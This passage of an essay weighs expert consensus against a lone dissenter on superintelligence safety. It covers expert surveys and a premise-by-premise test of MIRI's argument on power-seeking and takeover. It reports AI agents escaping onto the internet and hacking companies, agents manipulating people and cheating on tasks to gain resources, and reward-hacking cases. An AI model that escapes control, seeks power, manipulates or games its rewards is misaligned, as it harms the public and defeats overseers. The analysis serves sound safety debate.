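By then the argument had reached Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa. In 1999 he declared that the antiretroviral drug AZT was toxic and that the government would not supply it. He later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. The commentary *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that Duesberg served on Mbeki's advisory panel. The government restricted the use of a drug that a manufacturer had offered free, and obstructed international grants for treatment.

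Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many lives were lost because too few patients were treated. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they compared the share of patients who received treatment with the share the country could reasonably have treated, which they assumed would rise from 5% to 50%. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85%. In 2005, about 320,000 people died of AIDS and 23% of those in need received treatment, so the shortfall of 27 percentage points from the 50% target meant about 86,000 lives lost. The total over the six years was about 334,000. It falls to 227,000 if the country could have reached only 40% coverage, and rises to 503,000 at 70%. They also attributed about 35,000 infections in babies to the delay in providing drugs to pregnant women.

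The government was more responsible than Duesberg, and Mbeki might have found other reasons to refuse the drugs. But a rule that a question stays open as long as any qualified expert dissents would have supported the delay. Withholding a drug until everyone agrees that it is safe and useful sounds cautious, but in this case people died because of it.

### Why famous dissenters give no base rate

Wegener, Marshall and Warren were right about the main point, Duesberg was wrong, and the disaster Plaga warned of never happened. People remember dissenters for what happened afterwards, so a list like this is not evidence that about half of lone dissenters are right. Textbooks describe the ones who changed their fields, and Duesberg is well known partly because so many people died. Most of the others wrote a few papers or letters that nobody answered and that historians would not think to look for.

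History books can greatly exaggerate how often dissenters are right. Suppose that 1,000 experts each reject their field's consensus, and 20 of them are right. If historians later write about 80% of those who were right and 1% of those who were wrong, their books will cover 16 who were right and about 10 who were wrong. Someone who learned about dissent from these books would conclude that about 62% of dissenters are right, when the true figure is 2%.

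To find the real rate, researchers would need to list every expert who rejected a consensus in some period, before knowing the outcomes, and then follow each dispute for decades. No such study seems to exist. The surveys of journals and economics papers come closest, but they count criticisms of individual articles, and nobody has established how many of those criticisms were correct. Lewis's view that even well-regarded critics of a consensus fail more often than not is plausible, but it is also an impression rather than a count of cases.

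A proper count would also depend on who was included. If it covered everyone who has sent a mathematics department a disproof of a famous theorem, the success rate would be close to zero. The rate would be higher if it covered only active researchers whose arguments had passed review by specialists. The 2% starting figure in the survival calculation is therefore a guess, and a body that started from 10% would reach a very different conclusion after the same scrutiny. Two members who disagree about the dissenter may be disagreeing about this number, so it would help if they each wrote down their figure before reading the argument.

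### When dissent strengthens a consensus

Li and Hai's work on AI committees raised the possibility that a lone dissenter can make the majority more believable. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues for this more generally, starting from the fact that experts are fallible and tend to conform. In the early 20th century, for instance, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, though they don't exist.

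Dellsén considers a layperson who knows that most experts accept a theory. Some of that agreement may come from what he calls groupthink, in which a majority forms and virtually everyone else then adopts its view without considering the evidence. If so, the additional agreement adds no support for the theory. Groupthink tends to produce complete unanimity, so a few dissenters suggest that it did not happen. In his example with 100 experts, the layperson initially gives groupthink a 1% chance. Support for the theory is then strongest when 95 experts accept it, and unanimous acceptance supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

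The same reasoning applies to a panel of 41 experts. Suppose the body has learned that at least 21 of them say "safe" and, given that, considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the other 20 would follow the majority. Otherwise, each of them judges independently and says "safe" 90% of the time if the system is safe and 10% of the time if it is not. The result depends on what groupthink usually looks like.

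| What groupthink produces | Probability of safety if all 41 say "safe" | Probability of safety if 40 say "safe" and one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity 60% of the time, one dissenter 20% | 83% | 96% |
| Unanimity 20% of the time, one dissenter 60% | 93% | 91% |

In the top row, the dissenter's vote makes the system look safer. In the bottom row, groupthink typically leaves one outsider who refuses to go along, so the effect disappears. Dellsén proves a general condition of this sort, assuming that independent experts will almost never reach near-total agreement on something false. A consensus with some dissent is then better evidence than unanimity if independent experts judging a true theory produce it more often, relative to unanimity, than groupthink does. Dellsén's assumption is doubtful for the 40, because shared evidence can mislead independent thinkers together. If all the experts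 relied on one report, the percentages in the table are too high.

*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar result about judges who may be compromised. It states that the result requires the compromised judges to agree on a verdict whether or not the defendant is guilty. If their agreement had begun with a few honest reactions to the evidence, even a unanimous vote would still provide some information about guilt.

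Whether a particular dissenter shows that others were free to disagree depends on the facts of the case. A junior researcher who dissents and keeps their job and funding is good evidence of that freedom. A retired professor with nothing to lose is much weaker evidence. If colleagues have shunned the dissenter, others may be keeping quiet. Dellsén notes that pressure to conform is far stronger when a majority is unanimous and drops sharply once anyone dissents. So if the dissenter spoke up before the other experts gave their verdicts, some of them may have found it easier to judge for themselves.

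The body can also look at whether the experts disagree about questions other than safety. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that such disagreement can be a reason to think the consensus is justified. Experts who accept an unjustified theory probably reach agreement too easily, so they would tend to agree about most other things too. If the 40 regularly argue about how to test AI systems or why training works, their agreement on this system counts for more than it would in a group that never argues. Dellsén points out that this supports the claim that the experts' evidence justifies their view, which is not quite the same as supporting the view itself.

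None of this answers the dissenter's argument. Dellsén's layperson knows only how many experts are on each side, and Dellsén says his reasoning loses much of its force if there is strong reason to believe the experts have missed an important piece of evidence. The dissenter says they have. If the 40 have studied the argument and rejected it, the body can reasonably treat the dissent as a sign of a healthy field. If they have never read it, the dissenter's vote may still show that people in the field are free to disagree, but the body has no more reason to think the argument unsound than it had at the start.

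## What AI experts believe about superintelligence and how independent their views are

The panel of 40 experts against one is hypothetical. In late 2026, serious concern about advanced AI is common among experts, and a certifying body that consulted 41 of them would probably hear it from many. Even if only one expert in ten were seriously concerned, a random panel of 41 would have about a 93% chance of including at least two who were.

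*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This majority combines researchers who want to slow development with those who want to stop it. The percentage alone doesn't show what the whole field thinks, because it also depends on which researchers the surveyors approached, how many declined and what other answers the survey offered.

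In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. A later version lists 1,386 names. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they are not asking for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. People who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary could all sign it.

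In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The same week Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, joined the company's board and safety committee, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

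AI experts have not reached a consensus that superintelligence would be dangerous. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the answers suggest they are not concerned about it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and how to deal with them, and predicts that the survey would currently find "no clear majority". But the Statement on Superintelligence requires a broad consensus that superintelligence will be safe, and there is plainly no such consensus.

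The hypothetical panel is still useful, because an expert can be worried without accepting a particular argument. Fifteen members of a real panel might each be worried for a different reason, and the dissenter's argument could still have only one supporter.

### Samples and questions

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a widely quoted survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because experts have since had good reason to change their minds. AI systems have become much better at working on their own, at hacking and at speeding up AI research.

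More recent studies have surveyed very different groups. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from industry, academia, government and the community (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders answered a survey connected with a summit they were attending. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 researchers and engineers about their beliefs and about what they knew of AI safety. The table lists their answers alongside the others.

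| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors of AI papers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers (UCL) | Whether to develop AI as fast as possible | 29% for, about 40% against |
| 111 AI researchers and engineers (Field) | Whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed |
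| 272 experts on AI risk | The chance of the most serious AI catastrophes, with some precautions in place | Above 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |
| AI researchers in the November 2026 survey | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | More than half in favour |

Some of the variation comes from who is surveyed. People who think AI could destroy humanity have a strong reason to work on AI safety, so a survey of safety leaders will find more concern than a survey of everyone who publishes on machine learning. The same problem arises with the philosophers of religion in Lewis and Habryka's debate, who mostly believe in God. The safety leaders may well understand the danger better than others, but their worry doesn't show this, since it is part of why they entered the field.

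Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. AI Impacts approached about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat. Half of the respondents saw at least a 5% risk. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only a third of those approached. The surveyors took steps to reduce this bias but could not rule it out. Estimating the share of employees who support *Pacing the Frontier* is even harder, because nobody counted those who read the statement and chose not to sign.

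The choice of question matters at least as much. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon but not as fast as possible, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. A newspaper could truthfully report that 77% of experts oppose building AGI as fast as possible, or that 51% want it built soon or as fast as possible. The 23% is fairly close to the 29% that Tech Brew (2025) reported from the UCL survey, which put a similar question to a different sample.

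The same people can look worried or relaxed depending on the question. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is real but smaller than others believe. Likewise, UCL's respondents could oppose a race without fearing human extinction, since many researchers who want to slow AI down may be thinking of lost jobs or cyberattacks instead.

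Survey answers about probability can be inconsistent. In the 2022 survey in the AI Impacts series, the median answer was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may have played a part, but a difference this large is a reason not to give much weight to whether an estimate is 5% or 10%.

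*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that the Institute asked panel members what percentage of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and then presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone who is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 20%, whatever probability they assign to rapid progress. The post also mentions a 2023 survey in which a change of wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

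Experts may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants thought AI would play a part in so many events that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave AI a smaller share of the risk treated the other main causes as separate from AI. The two groups could expect the same future and still give very different estimates of the risk from AI.

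An expert's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion website to a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, points out that an expert with a high p(doom) may believe that the world can't prevent a disaster, or that it could but won't. The difference matters to a certifying body, because an expert with the second view might have a p(doom) of 50% and still think a properly tested system is safe to release.

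A yes-or-no question can hide how much risk the experts see. Suppose 40 of 41 experts call the system safe because each of them puts the chance that it will cause a disaster at 5%. The 40-to-1 vote doesn't show that everyone in the majority is accepting that risk. MIT Sloan describes the risks estimated in the study of 272 experts as far above the usual thresholds for what is tolerable, and those experts included people who thought a catastrophe was unlikely. The body should ask its advisers for a probability and for the exact outcome it refers to.

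### What experts know about the case for danger

Field emailed the survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% replied, and two thirds of those were academics.

The experts' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may be uncontrollable. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority.

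The least concerned people also knew least about the concepts that safety researchers use. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it, as had 70% of academics. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives that 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

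People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents expected such drives without really knowing the term for the theory that predicts them. They may have worked out the idea themselves or picked it up from news reports and films.

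Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more, but the relationship was weak. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, only 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI systems pursue human interests, hardly correlated with any of these beliefs.

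A few safety researchers may also account for much of the link between familiarity with instrumental convergence and concern about the risks. At most ten of them answered, most from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They rated their agreement that people overstate the risks at about 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for academics. If safety researchers were 9% of the sample and scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity with the concept (standard deviation 1.3), this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

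It is also unclear whether reading about safety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field tried to test the first possibility by having respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even contrasting passages produced similar reactions. This is weak evidence that arguments don't change experts' minds, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey and each had spent less than five minutes reading. Someone who studied the dissenter's argument for a week might react differently.

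The most concerned respondents, however, knew slightly less about machine learning methods and engineering. Premise 2 of the dissenter's argument is about how training sometimes goes wrong. If it depends on details of current systems, some of the people most inclined to accept it may be poorly placed to judge it.

Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These results are almost two years old, and some of the opinions must have changed. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI's new abilities in programming, mathematics and research have made it plausible that AI systems will design better AI systems, which will design better ones in turn. AI companies are starting to pursue this, yet Conitzer argues that people lack even clear frameworks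 for thinking about the likely outcomes. If so, an expert's long experience with AI may be little evidence of whether the expert is right on this question.

### Shared influences on the optimists

Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about superintelligence are until some of their views turn out right or wrong. Field's correlations are between different beliefs held by the same person, not between different experts' errors, but they suggest how errors could spread. If AI systems turn out to have goals of their own, everyone in the "tool" cluster will have been wrong about that, and probably about the off switch as well.

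Money could influence what experts believe. Many employees of AI companies own shares or options that lose value if a regulator refuses a release, so a panel with many such people might lean towards "safe" because of this shared interest. This is a conjecture about their beliefs. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that others overstate the risks (3.57 versus 3.27), but the survey included at most 18 people from industry, so the gap could easily be chance.

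In the July statement, more than a thousand employees publicly called their industry's work risky, which counts against the simplest version of the conjecture. But the statement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because signing it was much easier than saying that your own company's next system is unsafe. The signatories wanted tools to pace all the leading companies together, which would not necessarily put their own employer at a disadvantage, and many employees could sign without defying their superiors because senior figures such as Pachocki and Kaplan had signed too.

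Fear of an employer might still keep some people quiet. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Their reasons are unknown, though some may have feared for their jobs and others may just dislike publicity. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers at the main companies would stop work only if enough of the others had promised to do the same. The proposal makes most sense if many researchers have concerns they are unwilling to act on alone, which is plausible but unproven.

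Shared training is easier to document. None of Field's respondents was unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Experts who learned the same methods and publish at the same conferences may also rely on the same benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. How often this makes human experts miss the same faults is unknown. Li and Hai's correlation of about 0.6 was between AI models, and people may vary more.

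The same benchmark results can also worry several experts. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who commented on the July statement, cited two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as showing that AI agents can find and exploit real weaknesses in software. Anyone else who became concerned after reading those results is relying on the same evidence as Song.

### Shared influences on the pessimists

The dissenter may be no more independent than the 40, despite having gone against the field, because many people who fear superintelligence know one another, read the same authors and use the same terms. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had attended the same fellowship. The 59 safety leaders were attending the same summit. Some of them had written memos for it about what the field should do, though the organiser thinks many answered the survey before reading the memos. Such people could easily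 have adopted a mistaken premise from a common source.

Again, we can only guess how much these contacts shape their opinions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which comes from the pessimists' own camp, offers some evidence that they do, observing that many people in Silicon Valley trade their p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Someone who hears several colleagues say 25% may settle on a similar figure without making their own estimate.

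The warnings of September 2026 were also connected. One Anthropic researcher resigned, a colleague then put the chance of extinction above 10%, and within days well-known figures were supporting that warning. They may all have held these opinions for years, in which case the first warning affected only when they spoke. An outsider who counts warnings in the news can't tell whether that happened or whether the first warning changed their opinions.

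A public statement isn't meant to collect independent opinions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Part of the statement's purpose was to show people that others agreed. That may be an excellent way to change policy, but a certifying body learns much less from the thousandth signature than from the first few.

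Optimists and pessimists about AI share some expectations. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some from frontier AI companies, in August and September 2025. So few interviews can't show how common a view is in the field, but they can show the reasoning behind it. Many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology, and Field and colleagues trace this to one idea, that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. If that idea is wrong, both optimists and pessimists will have been wrong about how fast AI improves.

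A mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute offers a rare chance to compare experts' shared expectations with events. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave only 25% for 2028. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. By late July, Fortune reports, OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These cases may not fit the question exactly, and an event with a 25% chance is not very surprising. But both groups seem to have expected governments to act more slowly than they did, and agreement between the groups would not have revealed this.

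*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that experts' beliefs will converge as the risks become clearer, and that dialogue would speed this up. Regular surveys that recorded what each expert had read and why they had changed their mind would help show whether experts were persuaded by new test results or mostly by one another.

In the meantime the body has to treat both sides alike. Suppose a more realistic panel splits 25 to 16 in favour of "safe". If all 41 experts were independent and each right 60% of the time, the nine-vote lead would put the odds of safety at 38 to 1. With a correlation of 0.3 within each side and none between them, the 25 would count as about 3.0 independent experts and the 16 as about 2.9, so the odds would be almost even. If the body corrected only the optimists' count for correlation, it would put the odds at about 190 to 1 that the system is unsafe.

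## Testing the argument that superintelligence is unsafe

If correlation on both sides leaves the odds almost even, the vote can't settle the question and the body has to look harder at the argument. The best-known real argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* gives it as an essay, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are critics of the book but consider it the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. Suppose the dissenter submits this argument:

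1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. Most of the goals it might end up with give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A superintelligent system in conflict with humanity would win.
4. If the first such system has the wrong goals, people may get no second attempt.
5. Therefore, building superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

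The argument assumes that a superintelligent system would behave as if it had goals. MIRI's reason is that nothing can finish long, difficult projects unless it keeps working towards a result despite obstacles. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts its version by also claiming that current techniques can produce superintelligence. The certifying body's case takes this for granted. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

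Critics may have shown that a premise is false, they may still be disputing it, or few people may have examined it.

### Whether training fixes a system's goals

Engineers choose a learning algorithm rather than writing an AI system's goals into it. The algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its training tasks, and nobody can read the finished numbers and work out what the system will do in a new situation. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it left them with other goals, such as eating sweet and fatty food, that used to help them do so. After people invented junk food, eating sweet and fatty food no longer reliably helped. MIRI expects training to give AI systems goals that similarly match what their developers wanted during training but can lead to different behaviour in new situations.

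Simple systems already learn behavior their designers didn't intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another agent was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any.

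Thorstad, a philosopher, expects some mistakes of this kind but says a catastrophe requires much worse ones. A system that cares slightly too much about green tea has the wrong goals but is harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighed the harm. He thinks this is unlikely in systems that have learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, already far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

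Kraus (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that evolution is a loose comparison, because no engineer was there to pause it, test the results and change course.

MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. A very capable system with bad goals would also refuse to give people tumours, because it could predict which answer the questioner wanted. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is therefore some evidence about that model's values, but the same conversation with a superintelligence would provide almost none.

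The behavior of AI systems when they have more freedom is better evidence. In an anniversary post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Conitzer mentions another failure, in which models trained further on harmless reasoning problems then reasoned their way out of their safety training. He isn't sure that researchers clearly foresaw such failures.

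These cases support premise 1 as stated, because safety training didn't reliably carry over to new situations. They are weaker evidence for the extreme goals that Thorstad thinks the argument needs. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, which is bad behaviour but much less extreme than sacrificing humanity.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI systems could help researchers work out how to align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. People would then face the novice's problem again, with an AI as the expert. Kraus still finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help and safe enough to use. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI but thinks fully automated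 alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right.

Philosophers also debate this in journals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have challenged the hope that alignment will save humanity and replied to critics who defend that hope. On the other side, Thorstad cites earlier work by Goldstein on the moral understanding of language models. Premise 1 is disputed, but the dispute is now mostly about how badly training can go wrong.

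### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people the same way, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, an idea called instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replies that the desire to dominate is built into social species and that nobody has much incentive to build it into AI (*Why They Disagree* (2025) lists this among his arguments). But Stockfish captures pieces without any desire to dominate, so this reply doesn't address MIRI's argument.

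Philosophers have raised better objections. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents would probably pursue power;
- they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that superintelligence is unsafe depends on the last of the three claims, but he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

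Some of that support is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain models, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If you shuffle its preferences at random, shutdown will be its favourite only one time in ten.

Thorstad objects that training doesn't shuffle preferences at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to enter it. If counting outcomes were a good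 guide to what an agent will do, this would be an easy way to make AI safe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, rescues part of the premise. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take an option that gives it more power, in some precise senses of the word. But often neither option gives more. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two powers:

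- rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely;
- raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%.

An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose to rule that outcome out, which gives the agent a 100% chance of being happy instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose to make it more likely, which gives the agent a 25% chance of getting what it wants instead of 11%. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

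The prediction is firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because then it could get almost any outcome it wanted. Most agents in Tarsney's model would find this tempting, unless trying meant giving up a lot or they already expected to do well without it. If there were many powerful agents and none could hope for such control, his result would predict much less. So whether premise 2 matters depends partly on premise 3.

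Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, concludes that we shouldn't think such an agent is more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026). This is a real criticism of the premise, but Tarsney points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

MIRI says that most goals an AI could have would be very bad for people, and compares them to losing lottery tickets. That matters only if training picks goals roughly the way a lottery picks numbers, and Tarsney says that he has given no argument for this. Critics have therefore shown that the step from premise 2 to catastrophe depends on how badly training goes wrong, which is also disputed. They have not shown that premise 2 is false.

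### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI first equates this with 200 years of scientific progress, but concedes that experiments take time and that technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast. It still expects a superintelligence to have a decisive advantage, since it could prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to work.

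One reply from economics is that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger side gains more by overpowering the weaker one. People didn't go on trading with horses after they had cars. MIRI's answer seems sufficient, since the law compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking things by force.

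Kraus's objection that intelligence is not the same as power is harder to answer. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI systems could watch more capable ones for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other AI agents that could resist a takeover. LeCun similarly expects people to use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody knows how to steer these systems, they may side with one another instead, which brings the dispute back to premise 1.

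Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would be all-powerful. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They want society to put more effort into resilience and to rely on several kinds of defence rather than on alignment alone.

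Their evidence is good for predicting AI's effects on medicine or employment, but less good for predicting a conflict, because a hostile system wouldn't have to wait for a regulator's approval, though it might still need factories, materials and experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), rejects the view of AI as a separate species, which is close to what MIRI's premise assumes.

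Kraus also complains that the rest of the world hardly changes in the book's takeover story. The fictional AI, Sable, can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation exists. He finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI that capable. He has a point, but the premise could still be true even if this story is unrealistic.

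Much of this exchange consists of analogies with chess, horses and cavalry. Few people have worked out in detail how a conflict involving many AI systems of different abilities would go, so premise 3 has received little examination.

### Whether there is only one attempt

Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and correcting it. MIRI argues that this stops working at the first "critical try", when a system could take over if it tried. Developers can test weaker systems safely only because those systems can't take over, and a system with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a Mars spacecraft that has been tested only on Earth.

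LeCun replies that superintelligence won't arrive in a single event. He says people will first build systems as smart as a cat, then add guardrails as they work upwards. Kraus doubts there will be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to be fatal. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier, who had criticised the book, says its scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically different from earlier systems. A commenter on an online copy of *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

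MIRI can defend the premise without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could take over, and nobody will have seen how an earlier system behaved when it had that option. But gradual progress would make the last safe system much more like the first dangerous one, so tests on the safe system would be more informative. The two sides disagree about how much more informative they would be.

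Premise 4 is disputed, and the incidents of 2026 support both sides to some extent. Agents escaped and did damage, and people survived to learn from it, as LeCun would expect. But by the account of Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began escaping in May, OpenAI admitted part of this only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements implied. A three-month delay in reaching the people who need a warning makes it much less useful.

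### Whether anyone has a framework for predicting the outcome

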